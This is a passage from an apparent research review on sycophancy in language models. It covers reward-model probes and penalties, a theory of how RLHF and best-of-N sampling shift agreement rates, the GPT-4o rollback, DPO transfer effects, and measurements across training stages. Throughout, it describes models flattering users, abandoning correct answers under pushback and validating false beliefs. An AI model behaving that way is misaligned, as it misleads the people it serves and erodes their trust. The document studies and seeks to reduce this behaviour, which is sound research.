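Papadatos and Freedman trained a linear probe on 398 labeled examples, holding back a fifth for testing. About a quarter came from multiple-choice opinion questions, where agreeing with the user counted as sycophantic. A probe trained only on these gave a high score to any agreement, even with the claim that the earth is round. They therefore added questions with a right answer, asking whether a movie review was positive or negative, and labeled a response sycophantic only if the user was wrong and the assistant agreed. The remaining examples were open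 questions, such as whether to agree that 2 + 2 = 5 if it makes someone happy, and comments on poems that the user liked or disliked.

Probes on layers 12 to 25 all classified more than 90% of the test examples correctly, and the one on layer 16 reached 94%. It also gave higher scores to sycophantic answers on political questions, which were not in its training data. Papadatos and Freedman then subtracted the probe's score from the reward:

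corrected reward = R − λS

R is the original reward and S is the probe's score, which is positive for responses that the probe classifies as sycophantic. λ sets the size of the penalty. To choose λ, the researchers generated 32 comments on each of a set of poems and measured how much R and S varied among comments on the same poem. They set λ so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the original reward, which left the original reward with more influence. For instance, if R had a typical standard deviation of 1 and S of 3, λ would be 0.25.

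Papadatos and Freedman used best-of-N sampling to select the language model OpenChat-3.5's comments on poems, and scored them as in SycophancyEval's feedback test. Their measure, the positivity gap, is how often the comments became more positive when the user liked the poem, minus how often they did when the user disliked it. An assistant that ignored the user's opinion would have a gap near zero, and one that always followed it would have a gap of 100 points. Starling-LM, another assistant they tested, had rates of 70% and 7%, a gap of 63 points.

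In a trial on 20 poems, GPT-4's verdict changed 17.5% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the comments, so they ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

The main experiment used 300 poems and UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on human and synthetic preferences. Selecting by UltraRM's original reward widened the positivity gap as N increased, up to 32, while selecting by the corrected reward narrowed it.

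The penalty therefore worked on this task, but the training examples leave some doubt about what the probe detected. In the poem examples, comments that followed the user's opinion counted as sycophantic and neutral comments did not. A probe that gave high scores to any strong praise or criticism would fit those labels, and penalizing strong opinions would also narrow the gap. The political questions are some evidence against this explanation, because their answers are single letters with no tone. Papadatos and Freedman acknowledge that probes can be brittle and that many developers keep their reward models private. They leave measuring how much the penalty reduces response quality to later work.

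The probe also cannot show that human ratings taught UltraRM to represent sycophancy. UltraRM's developers started from Llama 2, which may already have distinguished flattering answers from candid ones. Testing this would require running the same probe on Llama 2 before reward training. If the probe did as well there, the ratings would have affected how the reward uses this distinction but would not have created it.

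Contrary to the usual account, Papadatos and Freedman found that Starling-RM, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, already reduced the positivity gap when they selected responses by its original reward. The penalty reduced the gap further. Starling-RM's developers used only synthetic preferences, so the labels may have lacked human raters' bias, but the model that produced them was itself prone to sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman also suggest that Starling-RM may have been too small to learn a preference for agreement that competes with a preference for truth.

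AI-generated labels can have the same bias. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's open model Gemma labeled the data by comparing responses according to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The researchers then fitted a reward model that gives each behavior in a rubric its own weight, much like the regression on hh-rlhf, and the weight for sycophancy was positive. Because they could see the weight, they could correct it by refitting the model so that undesirable behaviors could never add to the reward. Their other results stayed much the same.

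### Why agreement is hard to remove

Fein and colleagues tried a more drastic correction than a penalty. For each reward model, they subtracted the average activation for answers that disagreed with the user from the average for answers that agreed. They then removed the resulting agreement direction from the vector that the reward model converts into its final score. The same method substantially reduced biases related to length and expressions of uncertainty.

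For agreement, the deletion usually made the reward models less responsive both to users who were wrong and to users who were right. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, it lowered the rate at which AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted wrong suggestions from 50% to 36%. But on questions the model had originally got wrong, its rate of accepting a correct suggestion fell from 83% to 37%. On grade-school mathematics, the deletion instead raised the rate of accepting wrong suggestions from 76% to 89%.

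This happened partly because the direction they built separated agreement from disagreement whether or not the suggested answer was correct, so deleting it removed a signal that is often useful. Papadatos and Freedman had avoided this problem by labeling agreement with a correct user as non-sycophantic.

But better labels may not be enough. Fein and colleagues also trained classifiers on the reward models' final-layer activations to distinguish agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with right ones. They measured each classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.77, while classifiers for length or uncertainty scored close to 1 on some of the same reward models.

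This result is much weaker than the 94% accuracy that Papadatos and Freedman reported, but their probe had an easier task. Only about a quarter of its examples required separating false agreement from true agreement, and those concerned the sentiment of movie reviews. Their probe also read a middle layer, which may contain information that the final layer no longer separates clearly. Running both kinds of probe on every layer of one reward model, with the same questions, would show which of these differences matters.

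## When optimizing against a reward model increases sycophancy

A reward model that scores agreement too highly affects users only when developers train a policy on its scores or use them to select responses. Shapira and colleagues work out how much the rate of agreement then changes, which depends on the rewards and on how often the starting policy already agreed.

### Reweighting the starting policy

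The RLHF objective is expected reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀). For each prompt x, exactly one policy maximizes it:

π_β(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(βr(x, y)) / Z

The new policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by a weight that grows exponentially with the response's reward. Dividing by Z, the average of that weight over the starting policy's responses, makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

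To see why no other policy does as well, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r = (1/β) × [ln(π_β / π₀) + ln Z]. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

(1/β) × ln Z − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_β)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero if π equals π_β and negative otherwise.

Now take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A be 1 for a response that agrees with the belief and 0 for one that corrects it, so that the average of A is the agreement rate. Under the new policy, this rate equals the starting policy's average of A × e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the old rate gives Theorem 1:

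change in agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is the average of A × e^(βr) minus the product of the two separate averages, all taken over the starting policy's responses. It is positive when agreeing responses have larger weights on average than corrections, and in that case optimization makes the policy more sycophantic. If the starting policy agrees with probability p, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting responses, the same result reads

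change in agreement rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Suppose that every agreeing response gets a reward of 1, every correction gets 0, and β is 1. Then m₁ is e, or about 2.72, and m₀ is 1. For a policy that initially agrees 30% of the time, Z is 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 1, or about 1.52. The change in the agreement rate is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72 / 1.52, or about 0.24, so the rate rises from 30% to about 54%. If the policy initially agrees 2% of the time, the rate rises only to about 5%.

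The difference comes from the factor p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the starting policy nearly always gives the same kind of answer. Shapira and colleagues infer that a policy confident in its own knowledge will barely become more sycophantic. But in this example, optimization multiplies the odds of agreement by e^β whatever the starting rate, so with β at 5 the policy that started at 2% would agree about 75% of the time. Only a policy that never agrees is safe at every β, because reweighting cannot produce a response that the starting policy never gives.

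### Weak and strong pressure

When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the formula simplifies:

change in agreement rate ≈ β × p(1 − p) × reward tilt

Under weak pressure, the sign of the tilt therefore determines whether sycophancy rises or falls. When the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, the tilt has the same sign as the bias statistic B(x), so the direction can be predicted from the ratings. In the example, where the tilt is 1, the approximation with β = 0.1 predicts a rise of 2.1 percentage points, from 30% to 32.1%. The exact formula gives the same figure after rounding.

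Across a set of prompts, each prompt's tilt counts in proportion to p(1 − p). A prompt on which the policy agrees half the time counts about 13 times as much as one on which it agrees 2% of the time. A minority of prompts can therefore determine whether average sycophancy rises or falls, if the policy is unsure of its answers on them. The finding that 30–40% of prompts had a positive tilt is not enough to predict the direction of the change.

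Under strong optimization pressure, the average reward no longer reliably predicts whether agreement will increase. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which all agreeing responses earn 1, most corrections earn 0, and a few corrections earn much more than 1. Suppose one correction in 100 earns 5, perhaps because it is unusually clear. Corrections still earn only 0.05 on average, so the average reward strongly favors agreement. The table shows the agreement rate for a policy that starts at 30%.

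| β | All corrections earn 0 | One correction in 100 earns 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 39% |
| 1 | 54% | 32% |
| 2 | 76% | 1% |

With β at 2, each of the rare corrections has a weight of e^10, about 22,000, while an agreeing response has a weight of about 7, so the new policy gives the rare corrections nearly all of its probability. Conversely, if corrections score higher on average but a few agreeing responses receive very high rewards, weak optimization reduces sycophancy and strong optimization increases it.

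Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule. Let U be the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. That response beats N − 1 independent rivals with probability U^(N−1), and Theorem 3 states that

change in agreement rate = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

Best-of-N sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks responses. If every agreeing response scores even slightly above every correction, the sampler returns a correction only when all N samples are corrections. With N = 4, this raises a policy's rate of agreement from 30% to 76%, or from 2% to 8%. With N = 32, it raises a 2% rate to 48%.

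The best-of-N formula describes the sampling procedure exactly, but reinforcement learning algorithms only approximate the exponential formula, because a real network has limited capacity and shares its parameters across prompts. The theory treats each prompt separately, though training on one prompt can change the network's responses to others.

### The smallest penalty that prevents a rise

Shapira and colleagues also ask how to stop optimization from increasing sycophancy while changing as little else as possible. They consider every policy that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting policy did, and choose the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum π_β. Theorem 6 shows that developers would get this policy by running the same optimization with a corrected reward, r − λA, on prompts that contain a false belief. The penalty is

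λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀

The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing response by e^(−βλ), which lowers their average weight from m₁ to m₀. In the worked example, m₁ is e, m₀ is 1 and β is 1, so λ is 1. The penalty then cancels the whole reward for agreement, and the rate of agreement stays at 30%. Among agreeing responses, and among corrections, higher-scoring responses still become more likely relative to lower-scoring ones, so optimizing against the reward can still improve qualities such as clarity.

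The correction prevents sycophancy from rising but does not remove what was already there. Calculating a separate λ for each prompt would also take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts. The paper therefore offers a version with one λ for all prompts that contain a false belief, which keeps the average agreement rate steady but lets the rate on individual prompts rise or fall.

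Both versions need a detector that can tell when a response endorses the user's belief. Users often imply their beliefs, and a response can endorse one through selective framing without stating agreement, so any real detector will make mistakes. A policy trained against it may learn to exploit those mistakes. Shapira and colleagues have not tested the minimal penalty in training. Papadatos and Freedman's probe penalty has a similar form and narrowed the positivity gap in best-of-N sampling. However, they chose its size by a different rule, so their result does not show that the minimal penalty preserves more of the reward's benefits than a cruder one.

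### Optimizing against Claude 2's reward model

Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of optimizing against a commercial system's reward model. They sampled 32 responses to each prompt from the helpful-only version of Claude 1.3, then used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of the first 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. For comparison, they repeated the selection with the same reward model after inserting an exchange before each conversation. In it, the user asks for honest answers that disregard the user's own mistakes and opinions, and the assistant agrees. Both conditions used the same network, so any difference came from the added exchange.

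As N grew, selecting with Claude 2's ordinary reward model made responses less sycophantic on two of the three tests. The assistant adjusted its answers to fit the user's suggestions less often and repeated wrong poem attributions less often. The truth-prompted version, which is the same network given a prompt in which the user asks for the truth, consistently selected less sycophantic responses than the ordinary one. The ordinary reward model therefore discouraged these two forms of sycophancy for this starting policy, but less than it could have.

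By contrast, Sharma and colleagues found that feedback sycophancy and the repetition of wrong attributions both increased during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2. The model was already sycophantic when this stage began, so earlier training must have contributed. They reason that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy would have trained it out, but the sycophancy remained.

Feedback sycophancy and answer sycophancy rose during the training of an older 52-billion-parameter assistant, but there was no clear trend in how often it repeated wrong attributions. This assistant was trained against a different reward model, which had learned partly from the same preference data.

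Models repeated wrong attributions of poems less often under best-of-N sampling and more often under reinforcement learning, although Claude 2's reward model scored the responses in both cases. The covariance formula suggests that this may be partly because the two experiments began from different models, since a reward's effect depends on the responses the starting model produces. Best-of-N sampling also selected responses directly on the test prompts, whereas reinforcement learning used a broad mix of other prompts and may have taught habits that carried over to the poems. Reinforcement learning may also have applied stronger optimization pressure. Sharma and colleagues did not vary these factors separately, and they leave the interaction between reward model and algorithm to later work.

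In the most demanding test, a policy prompted to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 responses to each of the 266 misconceptions, and a reward model picked one response for each. Claude 2 then assessed whether the chosen response refuted the misconception. The test compared the reward models with an ideal judge that picks a truthful response whenever one exists. Across all the misconceptions, selecting by Claude 2's reward model reduced sycophancy, though somewhat less than selecting by its truth-prompted version and much less than selecting by the ideal judge.

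On the hardest misconceptions, the ideal judge chose a sycophantic response about 25% of the time, because none of the 4,096 responses was truthful. Claude 2's reward model chose one about 75% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model ranked a false response first even though at least one truthful response was available.

This does not mean that it would have rejected a good correction in each case. The truthful responses came from a policy instructed to agree, so some were probably rare failures to follow that instruction, and they had to outscore thousands of persuasive alternatives. The comparison is still relevant to training, since reinforcement learning can only reinforce truthful responses that a policy produces.

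### Does the tilt predict the direction?

The theory predicts that optimization increases sycophancy on prompts with a positive reward tilt and reduces it on prompts with a negative one. Shapira and colleagues divided their SycophancyEval prompts into these two groups, using the tilt they had measured on responses written under instructions to agree with the user or correct them. They then had a different model, a version of Llama 3 whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning, answer the same prompts without those instructions. For each prompt, they took the response that the reward model scored highest out of N and recorded whether it agreed with the user.

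As N increased, agreement became more frequent in the positive group and less frequent in the negative group, as the tilt predicted.

This result follows partly from the design, since the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the winning responses, but two problems could have prevented it. The tilt was measured on exaggerated responses from other models and might not have applied to this model's ordinary responses. Rare responses with extreme rewards could also have reversed the trend as N grew, as they do in the constructed example. Neither problem was large enough to change the direction of the trend in either group.

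The researchers also compared the Llama 3 model with a version trained with reinforcement learning from the same starting point, and the reinforcement learning version was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. This fits the theory but tests it less directly, because the paper does not report the tilt of the reward model used to train that version. Something else in the same training stage could have caused the increase.

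### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of optimization increasing sycophancy is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded from early use that the model's behavior was unacceptable. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

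In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two public explanations, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and called the resulting answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". It gave more detail on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), writing that the updated model flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Most of these behaviors are social sycophancy, which a test of factual answers would not detect.

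According to the second post, OpenAI weights and combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and how much users like a response. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

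The theory shows how this could happen without any signal becoming worse. If the total reward is a weighted average of two signals, its tilt is the weighted average of their tilts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal has a tilt of −0.5 and user feedback has a tilt of +1. With 20% of the weight on user feedback, the total tilt is −0.2, and weak optimization reduces sycophancy. With 40%, the total tilt is +0.1, and the same optimization increases it. Neither post gives the actual weights.

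Thumbs ratings are also author-coupled, meaning that the person who wrote the prompt rates the response. Shapira and colleagues expect the bias toward agreement to be strongest in this setup, and OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test sets. In a small A/B test, which compares the reactions of users on the new and old versions, people seemed to like the update. But OpenAI had no evaluation before deployment that tracked sycophancy, and its hands-on testers did not have it on their list of things to check. Some testers did report that the model felt slightly off, but their concern was more about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

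The A/B test was a poor safeguard because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to the reward. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training on those ratings produces more flattery, which then looks like an improvement in a test based on the same kind of ratings. An independent check has to use a measure that the training did not optimize. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and allow behavioral problems to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good.

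Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, criticized the first post as thin but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. The comparison is apt, including for the kind of evidence the post provides. Engineers write postmortems to find the likely causes of one failure, usually from records and their knowledge of the system. The timing and the rollback make it fairly clear that the update as a whole changed the model's behavior, but not which part was responsible, because several changes arrived together.

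To identify the cause, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without the thumbs signal, keep everything else unchanged, and score both versions on a sycophancy test. Neither post reports such a comparison or any measured rate of sycophancy before and after the update. OpenAI itself calls its explanation an early assessment, and writes that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Outsiders cannot check this against the reward data, and OpenAI had a reputation to repair when it published the explanation.

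Training on user feedback does not always raise scores on standard tests of sycophancy. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) tested models trained this way on SycophancyEval's answer and feedback tests, and found that training did not change their scores much. Either the models did not become more sycophantic, or these tests missed the change.

### Changing the reward and keeping the rest

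Researchers outside companies can train the same model on different rewards. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with rewards from an AI judge instead of human ratings. From a catalog of values observed in real conversations with AI models, they picked 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophantic responses, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. For each value, they compared grading instructions that emphasized it with instructions that suppressed it. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt.

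After 1,000 training steps, the emphasized instructions had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than the suppressed ones. Values that the researchers picked at random increased it in some cases and decreased it in others. The effect is small given that the researchers had searched for values likely to cause it, and they tested only one model. But this design supports a causal claim that the GPT-4o case cannot, because the paired runs differed in what the judge rewarded.

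The same algorithm can also reduce sycophancy. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) used GRPO with a reward based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a survey research method that scores people's answers together with their predictions of how others will answer. Several responses by one model to the same question took the place of the survey respondents, so the method needed no human ratings or answer key. On one dataset, the sycophancy score fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy when the user's statement was present rose from 80% to 93%. The reduction disappeared when the part of the reward that scores predictions was removed. The reward favors the answer that the model's own knowledge best supports, so it would preserve an error that the model already believes.

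Both GRPO experiments fit the view that whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on what the reward favors. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) complicates this view with a study of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers publish its training data. Many of its preference pairs involve no rater. The developers label a response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as preferred and one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, as rejected, assuming that the larger model's response is better.

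Qwen3-32B abandons correct answers under pushback 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. OLMo-3-7B did this on about 12% of questions before DPO, and on 35% after DPO on pairs in which Qwen3-32B's response was labeled as preferred over Qwen3-0.6B's. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels so that the small model's responses were preferred, the rate after DPO was 0.6%. The prompts and responses were the same both times, so the direction of the preference caused the difference.

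Yet the pairs contain almost nothing that resembles sycophancy. Only 4% of the conversations in the full DPO dataset have more than one turn, and the researchers found 11 examples in which a user makes a factual correction. In none of those 11 does the assistant give up a correct answer to please the user.

Blank and colleagues explain the transfer through the reward implicit in DPO, which is proportional to the log of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. When one model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for a response. DPO then rewards the policy for resembling the first model and differing from the second, including in ways that are hard to see in any single pair. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the log-ratio of their sycophancy rates accounted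 for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did.

The covariance theorem predicts the change on a prompt from the rewards for responses to that same prompt. It does not cover this case, because preferences on ordinary requests in OLMo's data changed how the model responded to pushback. The increase in sycophancy required only that the preferred teacher be more sycophantic than the rejected one, not that a rater like agreement.

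## How sycophantic models are after each stage of training

OLMo-3-7B already abandoned some correct answers when challenged, before DPO, a form of preference training, made it do so more often. If preference training were the main cause of sycophancy, models should show little of it before that stage. Researchers can check this only when developers release checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), which few do. The early evidence therefore came from partial comparisons, which disagreed.

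### Early evidence on base models

Perez and colleagues (2022) put their opinion questions to Anthropic models of several sizes, at several points during RLHF. Larger models agreed with the user more often. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, did so on more than 90% of the questions about philosophy and natural language processing (NLP). The number of RLHF steps made little difference, and the model with no RLHF was about as sycophantic as the models trained with it. The researchers suggested that models learn sycophancy in pretraining because the text contains many conversations between people who share the same views.

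The result surprised nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, because a base model has no obvious reason to predict that a character called "Assistant" shares the user's opinions. In a 2023 post, *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*, nostalgebraist reported that OpenAI's base models davinci and davinci-002 agreed with the user 53.7% and 53.5% of the time on one of the same tests, where 50% is neutral. A different prompt ending, suggested by a reader, changed the figures only slightly, to 56.7% and 52.6%.

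In an earlier run on the NLP questions, nostalgebraist found that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 agreed with the user 95% of the time and text-davinci-003 93% of the time. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning, but text-davinci-002 only with supervised fine-tuning, on human-written examples and on model responses that raters had given top marks. An older OpenAI model, tuned only on human-written examples, agreed 53% of the time. Raters' preferences can therefore enter a model during supervised fine-tuning if developers use ratings to choose the examples.

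It is still unclear why Anthropic's base models agreed with users and OpenAI's did not. Some readers suspected that Anthropic had already trained its "zero-step" model to imitate a polite assistant, but Perez replied that the study had used no such training. The two companies may have pretrained on different text.

*Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2023) studied Google's PaLM models on similar questions. Larger models agreed with the user more, and instruction tuning, a form of SFT on tasks phrased as instructions, increased agreement further. This tuning used no preference data, so SFT alone could evidently make a model more sycophantic.

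### Three models, followed from start to finish

Yang and colleagues tested three model families at every stage of training, choosing families whose developers release the main checkpoints and most of the training data: SmolLM3 3B from Hugging Face, OLMo 3 7B from the Allen Institute for AI, and Tülu 3 8B, which the same institute built on Meta's base model Llama 3.1 8B. After SFT, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 go through DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which normally rewards answers that a program can check. SmolLM3 goes through a variant of DPO called APO, and its developers then merge the result with another checkpoint.

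The researchers measured three kinds of sycophancy. For factual retreat, they used SycEval's method on 500 math and 500 medical questions, and counted how often the model changed a correct answer to a wrong one after a rebuttal. For opinions, they used Perez and colleagues' questions. For social sycophancy, they averaged four measures from *ELEPHANT*: emotional validation and indirectness on general advice questions, validation of Reddit posters the community had judged at fault, and acceptance of the user's framing in statements containing assumptions. All scores in the table are percentages.

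| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual retreat | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions (50 is neutral) | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
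| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the score after SFT is at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it in four others. Three of the four increases are for OLMo 3. Across all nine rows, the score rose by an average of only about 0.3 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and SFT establish most of a model's sycophancy and that preference training plays a secondary role.

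### What the averages hide

The three kinds of sycophancy develop at different stages. Factual retreat is highest in the base models and lower after SFT in all three families. SmolLM3's decline was less steady than the table suggests. Its developers added a mid-training stage on reasoning text between pretraining and SFT, and the rate of factual retreat fell from 65.9% to 24.5% during that stage, then more than doubled during SFT.

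OLMo 3's overall rate also combines two opposite trends. Training after SFT raised its rate of retreat from 46.9% to 60.6% on math questions and lowered it from 86.7% to 81.6% on medical ones. The rise on math, almost 14 points, is about twice the change in the overall rate.

Social sycophancy rises mainly at SFT. On general advice questions, OLMo 3 validated the user's emotions in 26% of responses as a base model and 84% after SFT, compared with 19% for human advice-givers. Acceptance of the user's framing changed much less. The base models already accepted the framing of these questions in 80–86% of responses, compared with 63% for humans.

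DPO had its largest effects on social measures that the average leaves out. When the Reddit community had judged the poster to be at fault, DPO raised the rate of indirect advice from 66% to 84% in OLMo 3 and from 67% to 83% in Tülu 3. But it also reduced how often OLMo 3 accepted these posters' framing, from 88% to 71%.

In a separate test, models had to say only whether the poster was at fault. SmolLM3 sided with 82% of the blamed posters after SFT and 54% after APO. A small part of that drop came from responses that gave no clear verdict, which the researchers counted as non-sycophantic.

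Preference training looks more important on the opinion questions. DPO added 7.2 points to Tülu 3's score, mostly on the philosophy questions, where SFT had barely changed the model's behavior. OLMo 3's largest rise came after DPO, when RLVR added 11.7 points. Pretraining and SFT did not produce that rise, but raters' preference for agreement is not an obvious cause either, since RLVR normally rewards correct answers.

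The ratios also understate the effect of the later stages on this test, because its neutral score is 50%, not zero. OLMo 3 scored 29.6 points above neutral after SFT and 43.5 points above it in its final version, so training through SFT accounts for 68% of the final excess agreement, compared with 85% of the raw score. For Tülu 3, the excess after SFT was 83% of the excess after DPO, compared with 92% for the raw scores.

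### A different result from the same model

Yang and colleagues found that DPO raised OLMo 3's rate of factual retreat by only 3.3 points, from a starting rate of 60.5%. Blank and colleagues found that it nearly tripled the rate for the same model, from about 12% to 35%. The higher starting rate left less room for an increase, but this explains only part of the difference. Going from 12% to 35% multiplies the odds of retreat by about 4, and the same factor would have raised Yang and colleagues' rate from 60.5% to about 86%.

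The tests also apply different kinds of pressure. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), which adopts Blank and colleagues' method, gives "That's incorrect. Acknowledge the mistake." as an example of the user's challenge. This challenge includes no evidence or alternative answer. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals always name a wrong answer, and the stronger ones add a false justification or an invented journal article. Half of the rebuttals come before the question, as a note stating the wrong answer. A model may follow a false citation because it treats the citation as evidence, so the combined score mixes deference with a failure to detect misinformation. This could make an increase in deference alone hard to see.

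How developers build the preference pairs also affects sycophancy. Blank and colleagues retrained OLMo-3-7B on separate parts of its DPO data. The pairs in which a GPT model had judged the responses produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy that the complete dataset did. The pairs built on the assumption that a large model's response is better than a small model's produced more sycophancy than the complete dataset.

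Tülu 3's developers used GPT-judged pairs for DPO, which made the model retreat less often in Yang and colleagues' test. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues found a larger drop when they used bare pushback on factual multiple-choice questions, with the retreat rate falling from 60% after SFT to 38% after DPO. But when Tülu 3 had to defend an assigned position in a debate with no right answer, it gave way sooner after DPO, holding its position for an average of 1.0 turns, compared with 2.7 after SFT.

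### Training a model to talk to John

Released checkpoints show the effects of one developer's recipe. Sun and colleagues instead trained their own models, starting from the 2- and 9-billion-parameter base versions of Google's Gemma 2. They used about 10,000 examples for SFT and about 7,000 preference pairs for DPO.

They also changed the label that marks the user's turns from "user" to "John". If a model learns to please the particular person in its training conversations, it should be more sycophantic toward John than toward anyone else. The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer under pushback, and how much more often than humans it validated the user's emotions when answering general advice questions.

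| Model | Measure | Base | After SFT | After SFT and DPO | Google's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Abandons correct answer | 2.0% | 63.0% | 56.0% | 76.2% |
| | Validation, points above humans | −1.6 | 29.2 | 31.2 | 56.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Abandons correct answer | 58.0% | 59.2% | 55.3% | 75.5% |
| | Validation, points above humans | 4.3 | 29.2 | 31.8 | 58.3 |

SFT produced nearly all of the emotional validation that these models showed after DPO. It also made the 2B model back down under pushback, a tendency that DPO then slightly reduced. SFT hardly changed how often the 9B model backed down, because the base model already did so at a high rate.

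The models were about as sycophantic with five other names from different cultural backgrounds as with John. The 9B model, for example, abandoned correct answers 55% of the time with John and 54% with the others. Sun and colleagues infer, partly from an analysis of the models' internal features, that sycophancy depends more on whether there is someone to address than on who that person is.

Google's own tuned versions were considerably more sycophantic on both measures in the table. Google's post-training included RLHF, but it also used different SFT data and differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot establish which stage caused the gap. The small SFT run reproduced only part of the sycophancy of Google's models, roughly half on emotional validation.

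### Why base models are hard to score

The two groups of researchers disagree about how sycophantic base models are, even when they test the same one, and this affects whether SFT appears to increase or reduce factual sycophancy. Sun and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B abandons 48% of its correct answers as a base model and 60% after Tülu 3's SFT. Yang and colleagues report a fall from 59% to 51% over the same stage.

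Base models continue text, so their scores depend heavily on how researchers present the conversation. Sun and colleagues showed the models sample dialogues with an assistant described as helpful, respectful and honest. Yang and colleagues used a plain transcript that ended with "Revised Answer:" after the rebuttal. That label, which the tuned models did not see, suggests that the next answer should differ from the first, so it may have inflated the base models' scores.

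Instability can also look like sycophancy. A model that responded to pushback by choosing at random among four options would replace a correct answer with a wrong one 75% of the time. The Gemma 2 9B base model's rate of 58% could therefore reflect a good deal of guessing. Asking the question again without pushback would show how much.

Many base model responses to advice questions are incoherent, so Yang and colleagues used only the coherent ones for the social scores in the table. For OLMo 3, these were 15% to 36% of the base model's responses, depending on the dataset. Without this filter, its base score would be about 37% instead of 53%. Base models did even worse when asked for a one-word verdict on Reddit disputes. OLMo 3's base model cleared the poster in 99.7% of cases and SmolLM3's in 0.2%, because each almost always gave the same verdict whatever the post said.

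Even a perfect test may not show whether a base model learned to agree with users from ordinary web text. OLMo 3's mid-training data, for example, which come before SFT, include Tülu 3's SFT examples rewritten as plain text, along with reasoning written by other AI models.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tests 13 checkpoints from five families on multiple-choice questions. Each question appears once without a suggestion, then with 40 differently worded suggestions, each of which names the correct answer in one version and a wrong answer in another. This design should make comparisons fairer because it can separate a general tendency to follow suggestions from the effect of one prompt's wording.

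These problems weaken claims about how much sycophancy comes from pretraining. They barely affect the comparison between SFT and preference training, because both checkpoints can hold a conversation and receive the same prompts. Emotional validation also rose sharply at SFT in both studies. For Llama 3.1 8B and Tülu 3, the increase on general advice questions was 30 points in one study and 35 in the other.

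### Who wrote the SFT examples

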